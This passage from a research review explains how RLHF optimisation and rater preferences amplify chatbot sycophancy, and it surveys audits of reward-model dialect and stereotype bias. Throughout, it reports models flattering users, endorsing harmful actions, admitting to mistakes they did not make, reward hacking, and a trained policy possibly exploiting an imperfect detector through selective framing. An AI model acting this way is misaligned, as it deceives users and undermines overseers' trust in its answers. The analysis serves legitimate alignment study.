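When the error comes from human bias, the omitted attribute may matter mainly to people who had little say in the ratings, like the information about financial aid in Siththaranjan and colleagues' college example. But the theorem assumes a fixed reward and a system that never stops optimising it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can gain from an incomplete reward if the system leaves the omitted attributes as they are. People can also gain by repeatedly updating the reward to cover whatever matters most at the time, provided that the system wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than they can react. A developer does something like this by stopping training early and collecting new ratings.

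In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply similar reasoning to a system that divides limited effort among several qualities, only some of which its evaluation covers. They prove that the qualities left out tend to get too little effort. Sycophancy is one of their examples. If raters struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing mistake, the reward gives user satisfaction too much weight compared with accuracy, and the system puts too much effort into satisfying users. Wang and Huang assume that raters have this difficulty but don't measure it.

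### Training as a reweighting of the base model

None of these results shows how much a particular bias will grow. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works this out for chatbots' tendency to agree with a false belief the user has stated or implied.

They start from the usual RLHF objective, with its KL penalty β. Let s = 1/β be the strength of training, so that a low penalty means strong training. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the strength itself, so their formulas look upside down next to those of papers that use β for the penalty.) For a given prompt, the policy that maximises the objective gives each answer y the probability

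$$\pi_s(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{s\,r(y)}}{Z}$$

where r(y) is the answer's reward and Z is the average of $e^{s\,r}$ over the base model's answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with standard calculus. The intuition is that shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains some reward but adds to the penalty. At the best policy, the gain equals the added penalty for every pair of answers. This happens only if the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one equals s times its reward, plus a constant that is the same for every answer.

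In this idealised picture, training only changes how often the base model's existing answers come up. At strength $s$, each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another by $e^s$, which is about 2.7 at strength 1 and 55 at strength 4.

The change in any behaviour follows directly. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Then

$$\text{change in the average of } g = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(g,\; e^{s\,r}\right)}{Z}$$

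The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to have higher weights $e^{s\,r}$ than correcting ones. The formula follows because the average of g after training is the base model's average of $g\,e^{s\,r}$, divided by Z. Subtracting the average of g before training leaves the covariance divided by Z. The formula also holds if g indicates whether an answer is long, hedged or written in a dialect that raters look down on.

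For a yes-or-no behaviour, the formula becomes

$$\text{change} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where p is the share of the base model's answers that agree, m₁ is the average weight of those answers and m₀ is the average weight of the correcting ones. When training is weak, this is roughly s × p(1 − p) × the mean reward gap. The mean reward gap is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting answers. If it is positive, weak training makes the chatbot more sycophantic.

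### From raters' choices to the reward gap

The gap comes only from comparisons in the preference data between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, because comparing two agreeing answers doesn't show how either would do against a correction. For each of these mixed pairs, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that they choose it and the chance that they don't. The average over all mixed pairs is the mixed-pair bias statistic. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and there is unlimited data, this statistic equals the mean reward gap, because the formula makes each pair's log-odds equal to the difference between the two rewards.

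The average log-odds can favour correction even when raters choose the agreeing answer more often. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine tenths of mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where agreement would be absurd. The agreeing answer wins about 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward leans slightly towards correction. Counting how often raters choose flattery could therefore give the wrong direction for the effect.

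The link also weakens if the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fit raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the statistic is 0.32 but the gap in the fitted reward is −0.07. They also prove a limit on this error. For example, if the true and fitted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted ones are off by 2 percentage points on average, a statistic of 0.5 guarantees a gap of at least 0.28.

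Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, even when they don't share the user's belief. Or they might share the user's mistaken belief and choose the answer that matches it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, since the person with the misconception is then also the judge. If so, having someone else rate the answers would reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues didn't test this, though *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that raters' preference for agreement is weak and varies with how the ratings were collected.

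### A worked example

Suppose raters comparing an agreeing answer with a correcting one choose the agreeing one 62% of the time. This gives a Bradley–Terry gap of about 0.5. Suppose also that the base model agrees with the user's false belief in 30% of its answers, and that the answers don't differ in any other way that affects the reward. Training at strength s then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5s}$:

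| Strength of training | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 30% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 10 | 98% |

At strength 2, the odds of agreeing rise from 0.43 to 1.17, a probability of 54%. At strength 4, the chatbot agrees more often than the raters chose agreement. If the base model had been evenly split between agreeing and correcting, training at strength 1 would have reproduced the raters' 62%, and stronger training would have exceeded it. The raters' lean is the same throughout the table. The example doesn't show which of these strengths is realistic, because that depends on the penalty the developer sets.

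Developers can also apply optimisation pressure without any training. In best-of-N selection, the base model writes N answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues derive a matching formula:

$$\text{change in the average of } g = N \times \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(g,\; U^{N-1}\right)$$

where U is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than the one in question. As N grows, almost all the weight goes to answers near the top of the ranking.

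In the worked example, every agreeing answer outranks every correcting one, so the system returns an agreeing answer unless all N answers are corrections. With four answers, the chance of agreement is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so a reward gap of 0.01 would have the same effect here as a gap of 0.5. Real answers differ in many other ways, so a tiny gap would rarely change which comes first.

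The two kinds of pressure also look similar in at least one experiment. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested both best-of-N selection and exponential reweighting. As the reward model learned from more comparisons, the improvement on a separate reference reward followed the same pattern with both methods.

### When the prediction fails

The mean gap gives the right direction for weak training, but a few answers with extreme rewards can reverse it when training is strong. If 1% of the correcting answers in the worked example were so good that they scored 3, while the rest still scored 0 and agreeing answers scored 0.5, the mean gap would still favour agreement by 0.47. Agreement would rise from 30% to 37% at strength 1, but it would fall to 19% at strength 2 and 0.2% at strength 4, because most answers would then be excellent corrections.

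The reverse can also happen, and is more worrying. A reward that favours correction on average could still produce a sycophantic chatbot if a few flattering answers had extremely high scores. Checking average scores wouldn't reveal this.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows, some policies can earn unlimited reward despite the KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, for which a looser penalty leads to better policies, but they warn that future sources of reward may not have light tails.

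Training hardly changes a base model that almost always gives the same answer, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. If the model agrees with a false belief in 0.1% of its answers, training at strength 4 with a gap of 0.5 raises this to 0.7%, compared with a rise from 30% to 76% in the worked example. This suggests that sycophancy should grow most on questions where the base model's answers are most divided. But the odds of agreement still rise by a factor of seven, and much stronger training could eventually make agreement common.

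The theory also assumes that the reward model has unlimited data and can give any score to any answer, and that training finds the exact best policy. In practice, reward models learn from limited data and carry patterns over from one prompt to another. Training is approximate, and developers often stop it early. Shapira and colleagues accept that these differences could alter how much sycophancy grows. The formulas are therefore more useful for predicting the direction of a change than its size.

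### Testing the direction of the change

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement with false beliefs. They took factual questions from an existing set of sycophancy tests. In these tests, the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's answer by asking if it is sure. In one, the user asks if muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure."

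For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to be accurate and correct mistakes. Three publicly available reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average than the correcting ones. The share was similar across the three reward models, the largest of which had about 7 billion parameters.

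The reward therefore leaned towards correction on most prompts, and on those prompts the theory predicts that optimisation will make a chatbot less sycophantic. The researchers tested the prediction in both directions using best-of-N selection with another language model, whose answers had not been used to measure the gap. Selecting from more answers made the chosen answer more likely to agree with the user on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely to agree on prompts where it favoured correction.

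The result fits the theory but is not very surprising, since the same reward model both measured the gap and picked the answers. It mainly shows that the gap carried over to answers from a different language model. The researchers also compared that model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning and found the further-trained version more sycophantic. That comparison covers only one pair of models and doesn't isolate the reward as the cause.

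The figure of 30–40% is also uncertain. The instruction to support the user may have made responses warmer or more confident, and the reward models may have scored them higher for that style rather than for agreeing. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and didn't control for length or tone. Agreeing with the user wasn't always an error either. For example, one sample prompt asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue. The experiment used reward models that were already trained, so it didn't test whether the raters' choices had caused the gap.

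### The smallest penalty that stops the growth

If the ratings can't be fixed, a developer can subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement on a given prompt:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the worked example, the ratio of the average weights is $e^{0.5s}$, so the penalty is 0.5 at every strength. This equals the reward gap, so agreement stays at 30%. With the rare excellent corrections added, the penalty would be about 0.33 at strength 1 and zero at strength 2, where training already reduces agreement.

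The penalty makes every agreeing answer less likely by the same factor, so the chatbot keeps what it learned about how agreeing answers compare with each other and how corrections compare with each other. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the only one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy ordinary RLHF would have reached, among all policies that agree no more often than the base model. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also describe a single penalty that prevents agreement from increasing on average across prompts.

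This correction doesn't remove the sycophancy that the base model already had. It also requires detecting agreement and knowing which of the user's beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes, for example by endorsing a claim through selective framing instead of openly agreeing. They didn't train a model with the penalty. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports inconsistent results from a different attempt to remove excessive agreement from reward models.

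## What studies of raters and preference data find

Training strengthens a preference for agreement only if the reward already contains one. To find out whether that preference comes from people, researchers compare the answers raters chose with the ones they rejected, or ask users what they think of agreeable chatbots. On average, raters lean slightly towards agreement, and much of that lean comes from cases where the user was right.

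### Predicting raters' choices

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, did much to popularize the view that human feedback makes chatbots sycophantic. They first tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user doubted an answer and asked if the chatbot was sure, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 fell by up to 27%.

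All five chatbots had trained on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the feedback itself. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. GPT-4 then judged which answer in each pair had more of each of 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness, or agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences. A feature counted as +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if B did, and 0 if they were level. The researchers used these numbers to predict the rater's choice:

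$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, φᵢ is the number for feature i, and αᵢ is that feature's weight in raters' judgments. The weighted sum replaces the difference between two rewards. The method is called Bayesian logistic regression because it starts with an assumption about the weights and revises it using the data. In this case, the assumption is that each weight is probably near zero and equally likely to be positive or negative.

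The 23 features correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out comparisons, nearly as many as the roughly 72% predicted by a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers. When the researchers left out parts of the data or hid one feature at a time, agreement remained among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone was sometimes stronger.

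No single feature had a large effect. Between two answers that were otherwise equal, having more of one feature raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to at most about 56%. In the Bradley–Terry model, that is a reward gap of 0.24, about half the gap in the earlier worked example. Training at strength 4 would then raise agreement from 30% to 53%, instead of the 76% in that example. So a preference this slight could still noticeably change a chatbot's behaviour if the reward model reproduced it exactly.

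The regression didn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong, so Sharma and colleagues ran a smaller test with 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that agreed with the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. To make the agreeing answers as persuasive as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

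The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. They had no internet access or other means of checking facts, and they didn't hold the misconception themselves. Their mistakes therefore probably came from believing a persuasive falsehood rather than from favoring an answer that flattered their own views.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 made similar mistakes. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, the agreeing answer scored higher for 95% of the misconceptions.

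### Separating right from wrong agreement

Three years later, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta checked whether raters favour agreement when the user is wrong. They used HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare answers from two chatbots on an open website and vote. In Community Alignment, raters in five countries choose among four answers. An AI grader labelled the validity of each claim the user made and rated each answer on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing what the user said. This gave 41,783 graded instances.

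| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

The gap is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less. In every dataset, the most common result was a tie. The gaps also depended heavily on what the user had claimed:

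| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, about morals or other people | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, about morals or other people | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Raters who prefer agreement with a valid claim are doing their job. The last row, which covers invalid moral claims, is more troubling. Voters on Chatbot Arena strongly favoured the more agreeable answer to these claims, while the raters for Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. In one such claim from the grader's test cases, a man says that his landlord ignored black mould for six months and deserves to have his ratings destroyed by posts from several fake accounts.

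The grader also flagged answers that agreed with the user when they should have challenged them. It flagged chosen answers only slightly more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Chosen answers were also less likely to challenge a user who was right, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. Part of the raters' apparent preference for flattery is therefore a reasonable dislike of wrong corrections.

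Differences of two points are small compared with the uncertainty in the grading. When two other AI models regraded many of the same answers, the chosen answers were again rated more agreeable on average in all three datasets. But the graders often disagreed about individual answers. On answers that all three graded, one flagged 42.1% for inappropriate agreement and another flagged 30.6%.

### How much the two studies disagree

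The two studies found effects of similar size on HH-RLHF, the one dataset they share. The +10.6% gap looks small partly because two fifths of the comparisons were ties. Without the ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time, compared with at most 56% for a single feature in the earlier study. The same calculation gives 59% for Chatbot Arena and 52% for Community Alignment.

These percentages measure slightly different things. Sharma and colleagues held 22 other features constant when estimating the effect of agreement, so their figure shouldn't include the advantage that an agreeing answer gets from also being friendlier or better written. However, they didn't separate valid claims from invalid ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did, but they compared answers without adjusting for other differences between them.

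The later study mainly changes how to interpret the lean toward agreement, by undermining the simple story that raters generally like flattery and chatbots learn to supply it. It leaves intact the finding that HH-RLHF rewards agreement, and Sharma and colleagues had claimed only that human preferences were part of the cause of sycophancy. Rewarding valid agreement may still do harm, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge. If users are right in most of the comparisons, then even if every rater chose well, a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general and reward it when users are wrong.

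The low figure for Community Alignment also calls for caution. The gap was only +0.7% among comparisons in English, so language doesn't explain it. But among raters in the United States, the gap was +10.1% on invalid factual claims and −14.2% on contested claims about the user's character or abilities. Each of these figures comes from fewer than 400 comparisons. Three of the researchers had also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset that had the most favorable result.

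### What users think of chatbots that take their side

People who rate answers for pay may judge them differently from people discussing their own lives. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about personal and social problems. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user 39% of the time. The article says models did so 49% more often. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, because the article reports its detailed results as differences from the 39%. If so, the models endorsed the user about 88% of the time.

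The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask if they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were, but the models endorsed the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

Three experiments with 2,405 people compared responses that endorsed a person's conduct with responses that disapproved of it. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real past conflict with a chatbot. Across the experiments, people rated the endorsing responses 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the source of those responses more, and were about 13% more willing to return to it. But endorsement also made them more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. If developers train on ratings like these,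 they reward advice that leaves conflicts unresolved.

The higher ratings didn't depend on having a personal stake, since they also appeared in the two experiments where people only imagined being in someone else's dispute. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters are most prone to reward agreement when they judge answers to their own prompts. But having someone else do the rating may help less than hoped if the instructions ask that person to see things from the user's perspective.

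The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral responses as approval, so the results don't show how much approval people want. In a study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

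More sycophancy doesn't always please people more. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the person's initial view than against it. When the researchers instructed it to be more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less keen to use it again, though the evidence for this was weaker. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already supply about as much validation as people want, but stress that their result doesn't mean people dislike sycophancy itself.

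Both results could be true if people like approval only up to a point, or if they want sympathy when they describe a quarrel but information when they ask about an investment. Either way, a reward built on users' ratings might keep a chatbot's flattery at a level that harms some users, though it wouldn't push the chatbot to flatter without limit.

Evidence on that harm is mixed. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule behind sets of three numbers. The rule was found by 5.9% of those helped by an ordinary chatbot, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random examples of the rule. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot made people's answers slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. It also brought people who started out leaning in opposite directions closer together, which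 82% of the experts they surveyed had not expected.

### Confidence, caution and length

Raters can miss an answer's mistakes because of its tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to score answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and another group to mark specific errors in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because they take more work to find.

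In a second experiment, the researchers instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious and uncertain way, and hid the instruction from the crowdworkers. They also checked a sample of answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. A reward model trained on such judgements would wrongly penalise cautious answers as less accurate.

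Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores, at 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher scores, because good answers may sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers scored equally well. They call this finding preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways.

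The cautious answers received the lowest scores, which suggests that raters dislike expressions of uncertainty. But the instruction also told the models to be defensive and to write as if they didn't know the topic. It raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the answers tended to be shorter. A fairer test would add one justified caveat to a good answer. Instructions to raters may also override their dislike of doubt, as InstructGPT's hedging about the cannonball suggests.

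Length is hard to separate from other qualities. The 23 features in the earlier regression included conciseness and thoroughness, which relate to length in opposite ways, but not length itself. A longer answer can be better because it contains more information, but it can also contain more mistakes. To show that raters are biased towards length, a study would have to pad an answer without adding anything useful and check whether raters preferred the longer version, which neither study did.

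A poor first impression can affect unrelated judgements too. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer with a question it hadn't been written for. The raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, though they had been told to judge facts without regard to the question.

### Who the raters are and what they are asked

Most raters are paid crowdworkers or contractors, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026). Their selection, training, pay and feedback all affect the quality of their work. Recruiters also narrow the pool. Hosking and colleagues, for example, used only native English speakers whose previous clients had approved all their work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Santy and colleagues, who found that language datasets and models fit the views of Western, white, college-educated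 and younger people best. They also cite Sap and colleagues, who found that people's beliefs and identities affected which texts they labelled as toxic.

Raters had different tasks in the three datasets in the Meta audit. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers were asked to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, people voted for whichever answer they liked, usually after asking their own question. Community Alignment studied how values differ among people recruited in several countries, and this focus may have made participants think harder about what an answer endorsed.

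These differences could explain why the datasets reward agreement in different situations. As the possible harm from wrongly agreeing with a user rose from low to high, the agreement gap fell from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF but rose from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena. Perhaps paid raters take more care when an answer could hurt someone, while people with a serious problem of their own want support. The large gap on Chatbot Arena for invalid moral claims fits both this explanation and Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts.

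However, the datasets differ in much more than their instructions. About 37% of the examples in Community Alignment involved users' views of themselves, compared with 13% in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena had the most users who signalled that they didn't want to hear disagreement. To isolate the effect of the instructions, researchers would have to give similar raters the same answers with different instructions.

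### Raters under strain

The same person may also judge differently on different days. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stressful or distressing work changes what raters reward. For example, a rater who has spent a week reading descriptions of violence might come to prefer answers that offer comfort straight away.

Like other biases that raters share, this kind of change may not average out. Suppose rested raters choose a comforting answer over a practical one 50% of the time, and exhausted raters 70% of the time. If exhausted raters make 30% of the judgements, comforting answers win 56% of all comparisons. Checking whether raters agree may not expose the problem, because people who work under the same conditions may shift in the same direction.

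Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis with five predictions and describe a pilot study to test it, but they have no data of their own. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from people who screen harmful content, with less from people who compare chatbot answers. Some workers may do both jobs and carry the strain from one to the other. Testing this would require records of what raters had seen, how long they had worked and when they took breaks, which public datasets rarely include.

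### What the preferences do to a model

Preference data only partly determine how a trained model behaves, which also depends on the base model, the other features that the data reward, and the training method. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on the human choices they audited, but they ran a separate training experiment with AI judges.

Sharma and colleagues also tested what happens when a model's answers are optimised for such preferences. They used the reward model for Claude 2, which was trained for helpfulness partly on the data they had analysed and for harmlessness on AI judgements. With best-of-N selection, they used it to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from an earlier model. Although the data they had analysed reward agreement, selecting from more answers made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who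 had written a poem.

The reward model still chose sycophantic answers when better ones were available. When the researchers put a request for truthful answers before each conversation it scored, it consistently picked less sycophantic answers from the same set. In another test, they instructed a model to be sycophantic and generated 4,096 answers for each of the hardest misconceptions. No truthful answer was available about 25% of the time, so even a perfect judge would have had to choose a sycophantic one in those cases. The reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time.

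As Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes about poems, although selecting among answers had made this rarer. It also became more likely to praise arguments that users said they liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so it must have come from the web text or example answers used earlier in training. A second training run used a different model and a reward model that had learned from some of the same human choices. In that run, the model became more likely to praise arguments users liked and to agree with their wrong answers, but there was no clear trend in how often it repeated their mistakes about poems.

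## What audits of reward models find

When a developer releases a reward model, anyone can check it for bias by giving it texts and comparing the scores. In the simplest audit, researchers score many pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as dialect or a pronoun, and check which version tends to score higher. Audits have found several kinds of social prejudice. They have also found a bias towards agreement, which *One Bias After Another* reports in current reward models. They reveal much less about where a bias came from.

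### Comparing scores

Each reward model has its own scale, so raw scores can't be compared across models. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) measured how much scores changed when they swapped "he" for "she" in sentences about people's jobs. The average change was about 27 points for one model and 0.002 for another, mostly because the first uses a much larger scale.

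Auditors can compare a reward model's scores for two versions of a response in two ways. They can count how often one version outscores the other, or they can divide the average difference in score by a standard deviation, which gives Cohen's d. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Neither measure shows how much training would change a chatbot's behaviour. A version that always scores slightly higher wins 100% of the comparisons, yet moderate training would barely make it more common.

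### Lower scores for African American Language

African American Language is a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. It has its own grammar, which often leaves out "is" and "are". In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared how 17 reward models score African American Language and what they call White Mainstream English.

One audit tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, each with a better and a worse answer. Software converted the prompts and answers into African American Language, using ten rules for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation. All 17 models were less accurate at picking the better answer after the conversion. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One prompt asked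 for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal above an answer giving the PIN as "1234" when the exchange was in mainstream English, but it reversed that ranking when the exchange was in African American Language.

The researchers also compared each answer with its translation. All 17 reward models scored the mainstream version higher, with effect sizes (d) between 0.44 and 1.03. This held even when the prompt was in African American Language, so training on these scores would push a chatbot to answer these users in a different dialect from their own.

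The results were much less clear for text written by people. *Rejected Dialects* also used 2,365 pairs that each matched an original in African American Language, mostly from Twitter, with a person's translation into mainstream English. Six reward models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American Language version significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. The largest effects favoured African American Language. These texts had no prompts and looked little like chatbot answers, so they aren't a fair test either, but they cast doubt on the idea that reward models give the dialect lower scores wherever it appears.

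A low score for a dialect could have at least three causes. Raters may have looked down on the dialect, the base model may have picked up the prejudice from web text, or the reward model may give low scores to any text unlike its training data. The third cause matters particularly here because the converted text was somewhat odd. In an earlier check of the spelling software, students who spoke African American Language rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

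The drop in accuracy also fits the third cause best. Both answers in each pair were in the same dialect, so a uniform dislike of that dialect would have lowered both scores and left the ranking unchanged. Mire and colleagues show that African American Language is rare in preference data and suggest this as a partial explanation. If they are right, the harm comes from which speakers' language developers collected, and it could have occurred even if no rater was prejudiced. To test whether raters are prejudiced, researchers would have to ask people to judge the same pairs.

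It's hard to defend a reward model that is worse at recognising good answers in some dialects than in others. Whether a chatbot should copy its user's dialect is less clear. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot less trustworthy when it used that dialect than when it used standard English.

### Open and covert prejudice

An earlier study of language models, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, did check whether unfamiliar text could explain the results. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method from linguistics in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speaker. They gave texts in African American or standard English to 12 versions of five language models, without mentioning race, and had the models predict what the writer was like.

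Three older models linked the dialect most strongly to adjectives such as "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The models were also less likely to match its speakers to prestigious jobs, and more likely to choose the death penalty for them in hypothetical murder trials. Tests with Appalachian English and noisy text showed that a general bias against dialects or non-standard writing couldn't adequately explain the stereotypes. A reward model built on such a language model could inherit this prejudice before it is trained on any human comparisons.

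The models gave much more positive answers when the researchers asked about African Americans openly. The contrast was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained with human feedback, whose strongest open stereotypes were all positive while their strongest covert ones were all negative. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback training hides prejudice without removing it.

A plausible reason for this is that raters usually see only one conversation at a time. They can spot and reject an openly racist answer, but if a chatbot recommends a lower-status job to someone because of her dialect, the advice may look reasonable unless they also see what it would have told a speaker of another dialect. Still, feedback can't be the only cause of the contrast, because two models trained without it, RoBERTa and T5, also combined positive open stereotypes with negative covert ones. All of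 these models are now several generations old.

### Stereotypes that cancel out

Reward models can also favour stereotypes about people whose group the text names. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 16 dedicated reward models and 11 chatbots trained directly on preference data. One of their tests, StereoSet, gives a sentence and several ways to continue it. After "My professor is a Hispanic man", the stereotyped continuation says he came to the country illegally, the anti-stereotyped one says he is a legal citizen, and an irrelevant one mentions a bruised knee.

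The most downloaded of the dedicated reward models, Skywork-8B, looks almost neutral overall:

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Anti-stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The total is close to even only because opposite leanings cancel out. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and 12 favoured stereotypes about professions, while none significantly favoured the anti-stereotype in either category. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven favoured the anti-stereotype.

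Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that current preference data counteract racial and religious stereotypes but not those about gender and work. Their results suggest that the base model may also matter. Reward models that ranked higher on RewardBench tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more, but across all the models with published rankings, this link disappeared within families that shared a base model. The comparison can't separate the effect of the base model from that of the training data, because models from the same family often have similar training data too.

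A reward model that disfavors stereotypes can still have poor judgement. OffsetBias-8B had one of the strongest leanings against racial stereotypes, but it also scored an irrelevant sentence above the stereotyped one in 69% of pairs. A chatbot trained on such scores might avoid stereotypes by giving irrelevant answers.

### How the wording of a test changes the result

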